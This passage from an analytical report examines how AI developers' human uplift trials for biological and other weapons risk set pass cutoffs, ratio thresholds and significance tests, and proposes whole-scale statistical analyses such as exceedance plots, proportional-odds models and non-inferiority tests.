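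A chart shows the results in 30 bars, one for each combination of stage, cohort and arm. An outside reader estimated from the chart that novices' pass rates were 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, and that experts' pass rates were 30–50% with the internet. If those estimates are right, novices with GPT-4o did at least as well as experts without it.

OpenAI still rated the biological risk from GPT-4o as low. At the time, it reserved a medium rating for models that gave meaningfully better help to existing experts, so a jump in novices' pass rates could not justify one. The next rating, high, was for models that would enable people with basic training to create a threat, and a pass on a written test is far from enough to show that.

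The card's section on biological threats doesn't report the passing score, the number of participants or whether any difference was significant. In the GPT-4 trial, 4% of unassisted experts passed formulation at a cutoff of 8. The much higher rates in the new chart suggest that OpenAI lowered the cutoff, changed the questions or recruited stronger participants, but readers can't tell which.

Without the cutoff, the size of the uplift is hard to interpret. Suppose 25% of novices pass a task with the internet and 60% pass with the model, and the scores in both arms follow bell curves with the same spread. The model has then raised the average by about 0.93 standard deviations. Here is how the same scores would look at other cutoffs:

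| Cutoff | Internet only | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | 63% | 89% | 27 points | 1.4 |
| As in the example | 25% | 60% | 35 points | 2.4 |
| One standard deviation higher | 5% | 23% | 18 points | 4.8 |

All three rows describe the same novices and the same plans. If the real cutoff was low, the chart provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o helped anyone write an excellent plan.

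The choice between separate and pooled tests would matter here too. Suppose each arm had 25 novices, as in the GPT-4 trial, and 6 passed a task with the internet and 15 with the model. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.010, but a Bonferroni correction for ten tests requires 0.005, so a researcher testing each task separately would not find the rise from 24% to 60% significant. If the same rise occurred on all five tasks, and passes on different tasks had a correlation of 0.2, a pooled test of each person's total would typically give a *t* of about 4.6, which is significant even after the correction.

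The card is also unclear about whether people in the GPT-4o arms could search the web. It describes participants as answering with help from the internet, from GPT-4o or from the research-only version. If the GPT-4o arms had no web access, the chart compares GPT-4o with the internet, and the uplift from adding GPT-4o to the internet could be larger.

### Anthropic's ratios

Anthropic ran its own trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for the acquisition stage. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

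Anthropic summarised the results as uplift ratios, dividing each assisted group's average score by the control group's. Gupta and colleagues list ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time. They classify the analysis as descriptive, so the decision rule was a threshold for the ratio rather than a significance test.

Ho and Berg (2025) examined Anthropic's uplift threshold in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic had said that a total uplift of 5 times, from an internet baseline of 25%, would mean "significant additional risk". That would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg pointed out that nobody could reach the threshold if scores stop at 100%, and that Anthropic hadn't stated the range of possible scores.

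### The ceiling on a ratio

Like a ratio of pass rates, a ratio of average scores has an upper limit if the scale has a maximum. Let *c* be the control group's average and *a* the assisted group's, both as shares of the maximum score. Since *a* can't exceed 1, the ratio *a*/*c* can't exceed 1/*c*, and a threshold of *R* can be reached only if *c* is at most 1/*R*.

The uplift ratio can reach a threshold of 5 only if the control group averages 20% or less. At exactly 20%, every assisted participant would have to write a perfect plan. If the control group averages 25%, the highest possible ratio is 4.

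Anthropic also expressed its threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which puzzled Ho and Berg. They guessed that it meant the difference between the two averages divided by the assisted average, or (*a* − *c*)/*a*. This equals 1 − 1/*R*, so a ratio of 5 gives 0.8. If they were right, the figure has the same information and the same ceiling as the ratio. Ho and Berg thought a plain difference, *a* − *c*, would be a more natural definition, but a difference of 0.8 from a baseline of 25% would require a score of 105%.

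In 2026, Anthropic reported average scores rather than just a ratio for Claude Mythos Preview. In a trial of 33 biologists with PhD-level training, those who had the model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The ratio is 1.73, and with controls at 0.37 it couldn't have been higher than 2.7.

The table compares this result with the earlier two. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the assisted scores are the published ratios multiplied by the 25% baseline, so they are only as accurate as that baseline.

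| Model | Internet only | With the model | Ratio | Highest possible ratio | Difference | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 43% | 1.70 | 4.0 | 18 points | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 4.0 | 38 points | 51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37% | 64% | 1.73 | 2.7 | 27 points | 43% |

The last column shows the difference divided by the distance between the control group's average and a perfect score. Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4 both have ratios of about 1.7, but participants with Mythos Preview gained about 50% more points and covered nearly twice as much of the remaining distance. So similar ratios can describe quite different amounts of help. This comparison doesn't rank the models, because the participants and tasks weren't the same.

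A ratio alone is even less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports an uplift of 1.97 times for experts on another planning task. A ratio of 1.97 could mean a rise from 25% to 49%, which leaves about half the rubric unmet, or from 45% to 89%, which might be close to a working plan.

The highest possible ratio also falls as the control group's scores rise. Unassisted participants may score higher because researchers recruit experts instead of novices, use an easier rubric or allow better search tools. If the control average rises from 25% to 40%, the highest possible ratio drops from 4 to 2.5. No model could then reach a developer's threshold of 3, which a very helpful model could have reached before, even though participants in both arms would be writing better plans.

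A threshold for the assisted group's average would avoid this. Suppose a developer considers an average of 75% worrying, provided that the model accounts for at least 20 points of it. Reaching that same 75% would require a ratio of at least 3 if the control group averaged 25%, about 1.9 if it averaged 40%, and about 1.4 if it averaged 55%.

The graders in the Mythos Preview trial didn't consider even the best plans fully viable. If Anthropic had counted only fully viable plans as passes, both arms would have had a pass rate of zero, and there would have been no measured uplift instead of a significant gain of 27 points. That result would still be useful, because it suggests that this amount of help wasn't enough for complete success within the trial. But a developer who saw only the zeros would have no warning of how quickly people were approaching complete success.

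### Small groups and unstable ratios

A ratio is also imprecise with 8 to 10 people in a group, and much of the uncertainty comes from the control group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of nine people typically differs from the true value by about 7 points. With the assisted group still at 63%, the ratio would have been 3.5 if the Opus 4 controls had averaged 18% instead of 25%, and 2.0 if they had averaged 32%.

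The difference would also have fallen, from 45 points to 31, but by about a third rather than nearly half. A low control group score raises the highest possible ratio, but it also makes the ratio less reliable, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in it.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger protections of its AI Safety Level 3 as a precaution, rather than deciding by the ratio, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. Ho and Berg considered this decision largely justified. They also noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had set no clear risk thresholds for their individual evaluations. Outsiders could find the flaw in Anthropic's threshold only because the company had published a number.

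*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which scores were close to zero. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan, ten using only Beam and ten using only Kimi K3. An expert marked 14 weighted indicators as pass or fail. These made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through its sequence of stages.

The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, a ratio of 16.5. But eight of the ten people with Kimi and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One Kimi participant scored 56, about 85% of that group's points.

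The same 20 scores look like this under other rules:

| Comparison | Kimi K3 | Beam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.6 | 0.4 | 16.5 times higher with Kimi |
| Average without the score of 56 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 times higher with Kimi |
| Median score | 0 | 0 | No difference, and no ratio |
| People scoring above zero | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Ratio of 2; one-sided Fisher p-value of 0.5 |

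If the person who scored 56 had been in the Beam group, in place of someone who scored zero, and had written an equally good plan, Beam would have averaged 6.0 and Kimi 1.0. The report calls the actual result evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, but randomly assigning one person to the other group could have reversed it.

Most people scored zero with either model, which is some evidence that neither can reliably guide a complete novice through the task in five hours. But one person in 20 wrote a plan that scored 56 points, and the trial had no internet-only arm, so it can't show whether that person would have done as well with a search engine alone.

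### Amazon's minimum gain

Developers' safety frameworks often refer to "material" or "significant" uplift without giving a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for proposing to measure "material uplift" in controlled trials without defining how much uplift is material. The Amazon trial reported by Gupta and colleagues includes such a definition.

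The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Amazon recruited people with limited scientific training and assigned them to three groups in each domain:

- Group A wrote a plan with only the internet on the first day, then revised it with the model on the second.
- Group B wrote a plan with only the internet and did not return.
- Group C wrote a plan with the model and did not return.

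This gives two measures of uplift, which the paper calls generative and revisionist. Generative uplift is the help the model gives with a new plan, measured by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is the help the model gives with an existing plan, measured by comparing group A's revised plans with the originals. The paper gives the total as 527, though the group sizes in its results table add up to 531.

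Technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. Operational experts estimated the chances of success and of interception by the authorities. Both groups also judged the plan as a whole. Each plan received four to six ratings from people who didn't know whether its writer had used the model. The paper averaged the ratings for each metric, without converting them to passes and fails.

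To count as material uplift, at least one metric had to meet two conditions, for both new and revised plans:

1. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.
2. The increase was at least 10% of the metric's range, which is 1 point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on a likelihood scale.

The second condition prevents a trivial difference in a very large trial from triggering an alarm. It also avoids the ceiling on ratios, because a gain of 10 percentage points is possible from any baseline up to 90%.

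In a trial of this size, however, the significance condition may leave the 10% condition with little effect. In the biological domain, 49 people wrote new plans with the model and 90 without it. If graders scored five stages on all the listed metrics, there were 29 metrics to correct for. With a standard deviation of 20% of the range, a difference would have to be about 11% of the range to be significant. Any significant result would then also meet the 10% condition, and a true gain of 10% would be significant only a little more than a third of the time. With 500 people in each group, a gain of about 4% would be significant, so the 10% condition would exclude significant gains between about 4% and 10%.

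The 10% condition also applies to the measured gain rather than the lowest gain compatible with the data. If the true gain is exactly 10%, the measured gain will fall below 10% by chance about half the time, and a true gain of 8% can be measured as more than 10%. Researchers who want to show that a gain is above 10% have to test against 10% rather than zero, as Snapinn and Jiang argued about pass rates.

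### Requiring uplift for both new and revised plans

Only the radiological domain met the rule. The paper's text reports significant technical uplift there for new plans but doesn't mention a significant gain for revised ones, although the rule requires both. Its table of earlier studies describes the radiological result as slightly above the threshold. Amazon responded by training the model on examples aimed at the problem and updating its content moderation. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

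In the chemical domain, experts saw an operational gain in revised plans that approached the threshold, but no technical gain. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved one type of plan and significantly worsened the other. The paper treats this as a reason to measure both types.

One reason not to require a significant result in both comparisons is that someone planning an attack needs only one way of using the model that works. If a model greatly improves existing plans but misleads people who start from nothing, someone who already has a draft still benefits. Requiring both results makes false alarms rarer but misses more real effects, as does any rule that needs several significant results. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two are independent, a rule that requires both raises an alarm 64% of the time, while one that accepts either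 does so 96% of the time, before any correction for having two chances.

Another problem with the revised plans is that no group revised its plans without the model. Group A had time to think before returning for four more hours on the second day. People usually improve a draft when they return to it, so some of the gain might have occurred with only a search engine. For example, if revising with the internet raised accuracy by 0.6 points and revising with the model raised it by 1.1, the measured gain would meet the 1-point condition even though the model contributed only 0.5 points. If Amazon had brought group B back to revise with the internet, it could have subtracted group B's gain from group A's.

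### Expert-level ratings without a comparison

Amazon applied a separate rule to the quality of the instruction people got from the model. Experts rated it on a four-point scale: far short of expert level, near expert, expert-level or beyond. This rule does use a cutoff. A rating in the top two categories counted as a pass, and a domain met the rule if at least 10% of the ratings were passes. All four domains did:

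| Domain | Rated expert-level or better | Met the 10% rule | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | Yes | No |
| Biological | 19% | Yes | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | Yes | No |

The chemical and radiological domains have almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but only one showed material uplift. The experts rated only work done with the model, so the percentages have no baseline. The model would have added 4 percentage points to the chemical share if 65% of plans written with the internet alone had deserved an expert-level rating, and 59 points if 10% had.

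Changing the required share wouldn't help. All four domains meet any requirement up to 19%, and the chemical and radiological domains both meet one of 30%. Only a requirement between 68% and 69% separates those two, and the domain that meets it is the one without material uplift.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is a baseline capability and doesn't distinguish one domain from another. They call a result uplift only if the model meets all their criteria, so meeting this one alone isn't enough. A model that never gives expert-level instruction is unlikely to help much, but one that often does needs further testing because it may or may not be better than the internet.

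A third rule compared the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the record of real plots. In the radiological domain, 3 of 42 known plots had released the agent, so the plans' estimated chance of doing so had to average at least 7%. It averaged 23%. In the chemical domain, attackers had used an agent in 214 of 387 plots, so the requirement was 55%, and the plans averaged 11%.

These cutoffs have a clearer origin than OpenAI's 8 out of 10, but they are lowest where past attackers failed most often, and some depend on very few cases. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 42 is about 1.5% to 19.5%. The radiological plans were above the top of that range, so this result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. But the rule again has no internet-only comparison, and the experts' estimates may not be accurate enough to compare with historical frequencies.

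### OpenAI's result under Amazon's rule

The GPT-4 trial fell just short of Amazon's minimum gain of 10%. OpenAI scored accuracy from 1 to 10, a range of 9 points, so a 10% gain would be 0.9 points. The experts gained an average of 0.88 points, or 9.8% of the range. Each arm's experts wrote 125 answers, so about three more points in total would have raised the average gain to 0.9.

The other gains were further away:

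| Cohort and dimension | Gain in points | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, accuracy | 0.88 | 9.8% |
| Experts, completeness | 0.82 | 9.1% |
| Students, completeness | 0.41 | 4.6% |
| Students, accuracy | 0.25 | 2.8% |

A researcher who mistakenly took the range to be 10 points, as it would be on a scale from 0 to 10, would get 8.8% for the experts' accuracy, which looks less close. Anyone setting a percentage rule therefore has to specify the scale's lowest score as well as its highest.

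The 90% confidence interval calculated earlier for the experts' gain covers about 1% to 19% of the range, so the data fit a gain well below Amazon's minimum about as well as one well above it. OpenAI's trial therefore couldn't settle whether the gain was material under a rule that treats 9.8% as acceptable and 10% as material.

Amazon's rule applies to individual metrics, though, and for those the significance condition would have been harder to meet than the minimum gain. With 25 people per arm, a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a correction for ten tests, the difference on a single task would have to be about 1.9 points to be significant, which is more than twice the minimum gain. In the pooled analysis, by contrast, if footnote C refers to the experts, their gain is significant without a correction but falls just short of the minimum.

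### Counting completed laboratory work

Hong and colleagues tested novices on laboratory tasks rather than grading plans. These tasks have observable results, so researchers don't have to decide whether a score of 8 is a pass. The completion rates for the core tasks were 5.2% with language models and 6.6% with the internet, a ratio of 0.79.

A ceiling is not a problem here because the ratio could have been as high as 15. But with only nine completions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. If one more person with a language model had finished, the ratio would have been almost exactly 1.

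In an analysis they added after the trial, Hong and colleagues modelled success across the separate tasks and estimated that language models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, but they are compatible because both intervals include a modest reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling of it.

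A developer who requires a significant difference in the main outcome would conclude that this trial showed no uplift, while one who uses the best estimate across tasks would conclude that it showed modest uplift. Neither estimate rules out a doubling, and this matters most if a doubling would be dangerous. The later analysis uses more of the data, but it is weaker evidence of uplift because it wasn't planned.

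The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* contrasts the mixed laboratory results with a trial that used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. In that trial, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review suggests from this that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

The ratios suggest a real difference, since the 95% interval for the computer-based trial (2.63 to 6.87) is just above the interval for the laboratory tasks. But the computer-based trial's ratio of 4.16 is possible only if the internet-only group answered less than about 24% correctly. On a laboratory task that half the internet-only group completes, the ratio can't exceed 2, so even a model that enabled everyone to succeed would appear less than half as helpful as the one in the computer-based trial.

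## Analyses that use the whole scale

A researcher can estimate how many people reach a worrying score and still use every score in the trial. The simplest way is to report the pass rate at every possible cutoff. A statistical model can go further by using the scores of people who got a 4 or 6 to help estimate how many would score 8.

### A curve for each arm

An exceedance plot has scores along the bottom and one line per arm, showing the share of people who got each score or higher. Each line starts at 100% and falls towards zero. Readers can compare the arms at whatever score worries them, such as 7, or 9 if they worry only about near-perfect plans.

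The vertical gap between the lines is the difference in pass rates at that score, and the horizontal gap is the number of points the model adds. In the invented trial with an uplift of 0.88 points, 44% of the internet-only arm scored at least 6 and 44% of the assisted arm scored at least 7, while 24% scored at least 7 without the model and 24% scored at least 8 with it. The assisted line is the internet-only line moved about one point to the right, which is hard to see from differences or ratios of pass rates. In the second invented trial, where the model helps only people who were already close to a working plan, the two lines would coincide up to a score of 7 and then separate.

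Pain researchers use the same plot and call it a cumulative proportion of responders analysis. *Numbers needed to treat calculated from responder rates give a better indication*, a paper on osteoarthritis trials, recommends reporting it alongside the shares of patients who reach particular levels of relief, such as 30%, 50% and 70%. *Tetrodotoxin for Moderate to Severe Cancer-Related Pain* reports a trial in which a response meant a fall in pain of at least 30%. In its plot, the treated and placebo arms are well apart at every other percentage too, at least in the later period after the injections, so the difference between them didn't depend on choosing 30%.

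Readers can misuse the plot by looking for the widest gap, which amounts to picking the best cutoff after seeing the results. With 25 people per arm, the widest gap has to be about 35 percentage points to be significant at the one-sided 0.05 level, and in the first invented trial it is only 24.

### One odds ratio for every cutoff

The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. At a cutoff of 8, the first invented trial has pass rates of 12% without the model and 24% with it, so the odds are 0.14 (0.12/0.88) and 0.32 (0.24/0.76). Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 2.3. An odds ratio has no upper limit, unlike a ratio of pass rates.

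The odds ratio also varies less from cutoff to cutoff than the difference in pass rates. At cutoffs of 6, 7, 8 and 9, the odds ratios are 2.7, 2.5, 2.3 and 2.1, while the difference in pass rates falls from 24 percentage points at 6 to 4 at 9. The odds ratios at cutoffs of 4 and 5 are somewhat higher, at 3.3 and 3.5. With so few people, all six odds ratios are compatible with a single value.

The proportional-odds model assumes that there is a single value:

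log(odds of scoring at least *k*) = *a*ₖ + *b* × assisted

Here "assisted" is 1 for people with the AI model and 0 for everyone else. Each cutoff has its own *a*ₖ, which reflects how hard that score is to reach with only the internet. All the cutoffs share one *b*, and e^*b* is the common odds ratio. The estimates are the values of *a*ₖ and *b* that make the observed scores most likely. In the first invented trial, *b* is about 1.0, so the odds ratio is about 2.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0 to 7.4.

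The model's pass rates are close to the observed ones:

| Cutoff | Internet only, observed | Internet only, model | Assisted, observed | Assisted, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 89% | 96% | 95% |
| 5 | 68% | 70% | 88% | 86% |
| 6 | 44% | 44% | 68% | 68% |
| 7 | 24% | 23% | 44% | 45% |
| 8 | 12% | 11% | 24% | 25% |
| 9 | 4% | 3% | 8% | 9% |

The estimates for a cutoff of 8 come from three steps:

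1. The fitted *a*₈ is −2.10. The odds of scoring at least 8 without the model are therefore e^−2.10, or 0.12, which is a pass rate of 11%.
2. Multiplying these odds by 2.7 gives 0.33, which is a pass rate of 25%.
3. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 29.

Comparing only the number of passes, three against six, gives a difference of 12 points, with an interval from about −9 to 33. The trial would need about twice as many people to narrow that interval as much as the proportional-odds model does. The model's extra precision comes from the people who scored well below 8, whose scores help to estimate *b*.

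That works only if *b* is about the same at every cutoff. In the second invented trial, the odds ratio is 1 at every cutoff up to 7, then 2.3 at 8 and 7.6 at 9. The proportional-odds model averages these into a common odds ratio of about 1.2. Its fitted rates of scoring 9 are 13% without the AI model and 15% with it, but the observed rates were 4% and 24%. A researcher who reported only the fitted values would miss this large increase, which is the most worrying result in the trial.

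Comparing the fitted rates with the exceedance plot would reveal the problem here. A formal test of the assumption would have little power in a trial this small. Researchers who expect an effect only at the top can give the top cutoffs their own *b*, but then they lose most of the extra precision.

Hong and colleagues used proportional-odds models in their laboratory trial. They divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded the furthest step each person completed, much as OpenAI's rubric recorded how far a plan got before its first error. The assisted arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. For each task, the estimated probability that AI assistance helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

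The one exception was the final step of the molecular cloning task. People with language models generally got further on that task but did not finish it more often, and a single odds ratio can't show both. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but an eight-week trial can't show whether they would.

### The chance that an assisted plan scores higher

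A third summary is the probability that a randomly chosen assisted plan outscores a randomly chosen unassisted one. The first invented trial has 625 possible pairs (25 × 25). The assisted plan scores higher in 361 pairs, lower in 166, and the same in 98. Counting each tie as half a win gives 410/625, or about 0.66, with a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.81. If the model had no effect, the probability would be 0.5.

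The Mann-Whitney test is based on the same count of pairs, so this probability is a natural estimate to report with it. But a probability of 0.66 doesn't mean the model helped 66% of people. In this example, 22 of the 25 assisted people gained a point, and the probability is only 0.66 because people's scores differed so much to begin with.

The probability also doesn't measure how good the plans are. If everyone in both arms had scored two points lower, it would still be 0.66, though nobody would have scored 8. In the second invented trial it is only 0.52, because most of the 625 pairs involve people whom the model didn't help. The probability is more useful for summarizing results across the whole scale than for answering questions about dangerous plans.

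### Participants and tasks in one model

A multilevel model removes the need to choose between separate tests and a pooled one, because it estimates the overall uplift and the uplift on each task together. For passes and fails, a simple version is:

log(odds that person *i* passes task *j*) = *a* + *b* × assistedᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ × assistedᵢ

The average uplift is *b*. Each person has a *u*ᵢ, which is higher for people who do well on every task, and each task has a *v*ⱼ, which is higher for easier tasks. The last term, *w*ⱼ, is how much the uplift on task *j* differs from the average. Statisticians call *u*, *v* and *w* random effects, because the model treats them as draws from bell curves and estimates how wide those curves are.

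A multilevel model for the scores pulls each task's estimated uplift towards the average across tasks, which is called partial pooling. Suppose the average uplift over five tasks is 0.9 points, but formulation shows 2.5. Under the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's trial, luck typically moves a single task's result by about 0.6 points relative to the average. If the true uplift also varies between tasks by about 0.6 points, the model's estimate for formulation is 1.7, halfway between 0.9 and 2.5. The estimate is close to 0.9 if the true uplift hardly varies between tasks, and close to 2.5 if it varies a great deal. Partial pooling makes a Bonferroni correction less necessary because it has already pulled extreme results towards the average.

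Five tasks provide little evidence about how much uplift varies between tasks, so the result can depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model of this kind to the pass/fail results from all five of their tasks. A Bayesian model combines the data with a starting assumption about plausible effects and gives the probability of each possible value. For the three core tasks together, they estimated that people were 1.32 times as likely to succeed with language models, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the true ratio was above 1. Unlike the raw ratio of 0.79, this estimate used results from people who completed some of the tasks but not all three.

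They compared four models and chose the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting. The other three gave similar overall estimates but different estimates for individual tasks, so the overall estimate is more reliable. Results for individual tasks are also hard to interpret because trial participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to finish some before starting others.

Their multilevel model used only passes and fails, while their models of the furthest step treated each task separately. A researcher could combine the two approaches by adding random effects for people and tasks to the proportional-odds model. Fitting this model to OpenAI's 250 expert accuracy scores, with separate values of *a*ₖ for each task's rubric, would give estimates of the average uplift, the uplift on each task and the pass rate at any cutoff.

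### Testing whether uplift is below a limit

Suppose two trials both find no significant uplift, but the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.3 points in one and from −1 to 4 points in the other. The first trial is good evidence that the model gives little help, while the second is compatible with a very large effect. A safety team needs the intervals to distinguish these results, since both are "not significant".

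Hong and colleagues emphasise the top of their interval for a typical task, 2.62, and conclude that mid-2025 models probably did not multiply novices' success on such a task by more than that. This would reassure a company whose limit was a factor of 3, but not one whose limit was 2. They also warn against treating the figure as a worst case, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it.

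A researcher can turn this reasoning into a test:

1. Before the trial, choose the smallest uplift that would be worrying, *L*.
2. Assume that the true uplift is at least *L*.
3. Subtract the measured uplift from *L*, and divide the result by the amount the measured uplift typically varies by chance. This gives a *t*, as in an ordinary t-test.
4. If the one-sided p-value is below 0.05, conclude that the true uplift is less than *L*.

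In the first invented trial, the measured uplift is 0.88 points, with a standard error of 0.45. If *L* is 2 points, *t* is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.009, so the trial rules out an uplift that large. If *L* is 1.5 points, the p-value is about 0.09 and the trial doesn't rule it out. The trial therefore shows that the model raises scores, but by less than 2 points.

Medical researchers use this kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. The equivalence tests that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also check a limit in the other direction. A misuse trial can usually skip that second check, because a model that greatly lowers the quality of dangerous plans is not a concern.

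With this test, a small sample alone can't produce a reassuring result. Under the earlier assumptions, a trial with 25 people per arm has an 80% chance of ruling out an average uplift of 1.2 points over five tasks if the model has no effect. Ruling out 1 point would take about 35 people per arm, or about 140 if the true uplift were half a point.

A careless trial can make a model look safe. If assisted participants ignore the model or internet-only participants secretly use one, the arms become more alike and the measured uplift shrinks. Hong and colleagues found that four of the 76 people in their internet-only arm reported occasionally using AI, and that excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Dropouts can also shrink the measured uplift. On the cell culture task, the assisted arm's success rate was about 14 percentage points higher than the internet-only arm's when the analysis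 counted everyone, and 17 points higher among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The second comparison is not fully randomised, since the model may have affected who kept attending, but a developer claiming that uplift is below a limit should report both.

### Recommendations on outcomes and power

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state in the abstract whether a trial is exploratory or is meant to show or rule out a difference. This would make it harder to present a failure to find uplift as proof of safety. Before the trial, researchers should also choose one primary outcome, the smallest effect the trial can detect and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Afterwards, they should report the effect in its original units and as a standardised effect size, with a 95% confidence interval, and check whether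 other reasonable analyses give the same result.

The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is little earlier evidence. At their significance level of 0.005, a two-sided test with 80% power would need roughly 170 to 300 people per arm. This threshold keeps the yes-or-no verdict but makes it stricter. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves trials, as the framework acknowledges.

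*STREAM (ChemBio)* is mainly a standard for reporting tests of AI models on their own, and it states that its criteria are not sufficient for uplift trials. Its approach to thresholds is still useful. Developers should report which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they decided this before the test. In one of its examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the capability is absent, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it is present and calls for more testing. An uplift trial could likewise use a threshold to rule out a serious effect without treating every higher result as proof of one.

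The standard requires a measure of uncertainty and encourages developers to plot all the scores. It describes the average and the maximum as likely to be the most informative summaries in most cases. However, the maximum is a poor way to compare human-participant trials, because the best of 100 plans will usually score higher than the best of 25 even if the model is the same. An exceedance plot also covers the highest scores, but it shows the share of plans in each arm that reach them.

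*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues against formal hypothesis tests altogether, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. It reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with only the internet. The result depends on what counts as success:

| Definition of success | Internet only | With ChatGPT | Ratio | One-sided Fisher p-value |
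|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| Final product confirmed by a laboratory test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

A single pass/fail result from ten participants would mean little, and the researchers learned more by watching them work. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice told participants to press buttons that did not exist on the equipment. The paper recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage. It accepts a pass/fail outcome if a specific description of the attacker and their goal calls for one.

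The paper also argues that uplift studies don't currently feed into "go/no-go" decisions that need one clear answer. That claim is less convincing for developers' own trials, since companies use them when deciding which safeguards a model needs. Variation between people doesn't rule out estimating uplift either. Random assignment stops that variation from systematically favouring one arm, and the confidence interval shows how much uncertainty it leaves. Detailed observations can explain how a model helps, but a company also needs to know roughly how much it helps.

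### Applying a line to an estimate

A company can't decide whether to release a model from an interval of −1 to 29 percentage points alone. It still needs a threshold, but it can apply that threshold to the estimate. For example, it could decide in advance to add stronger safeguards unless a trial rules out an increase of 20 percentage points in the share of people who score at least 8. In the first invented trial, the proportional-odds model gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 26 percentage points, so the company would add the safeguards under this rule but not if it had set the threshold at 30.

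Someone still has to justify the score of 8 and the increase of 20 points, but these numbers are part of the decision, not the data. A regulator who thinks a score of 7 is already dangerous can apply a different rule to the same results.

Analyses that use the whole scale are more complex than a pass/fail test and leave the analyst more choices after seeing the data. Researchers can reduce this disadvantage by publishing the model and its code before the trial and reporting the plain pass rates beside the modelled ones.
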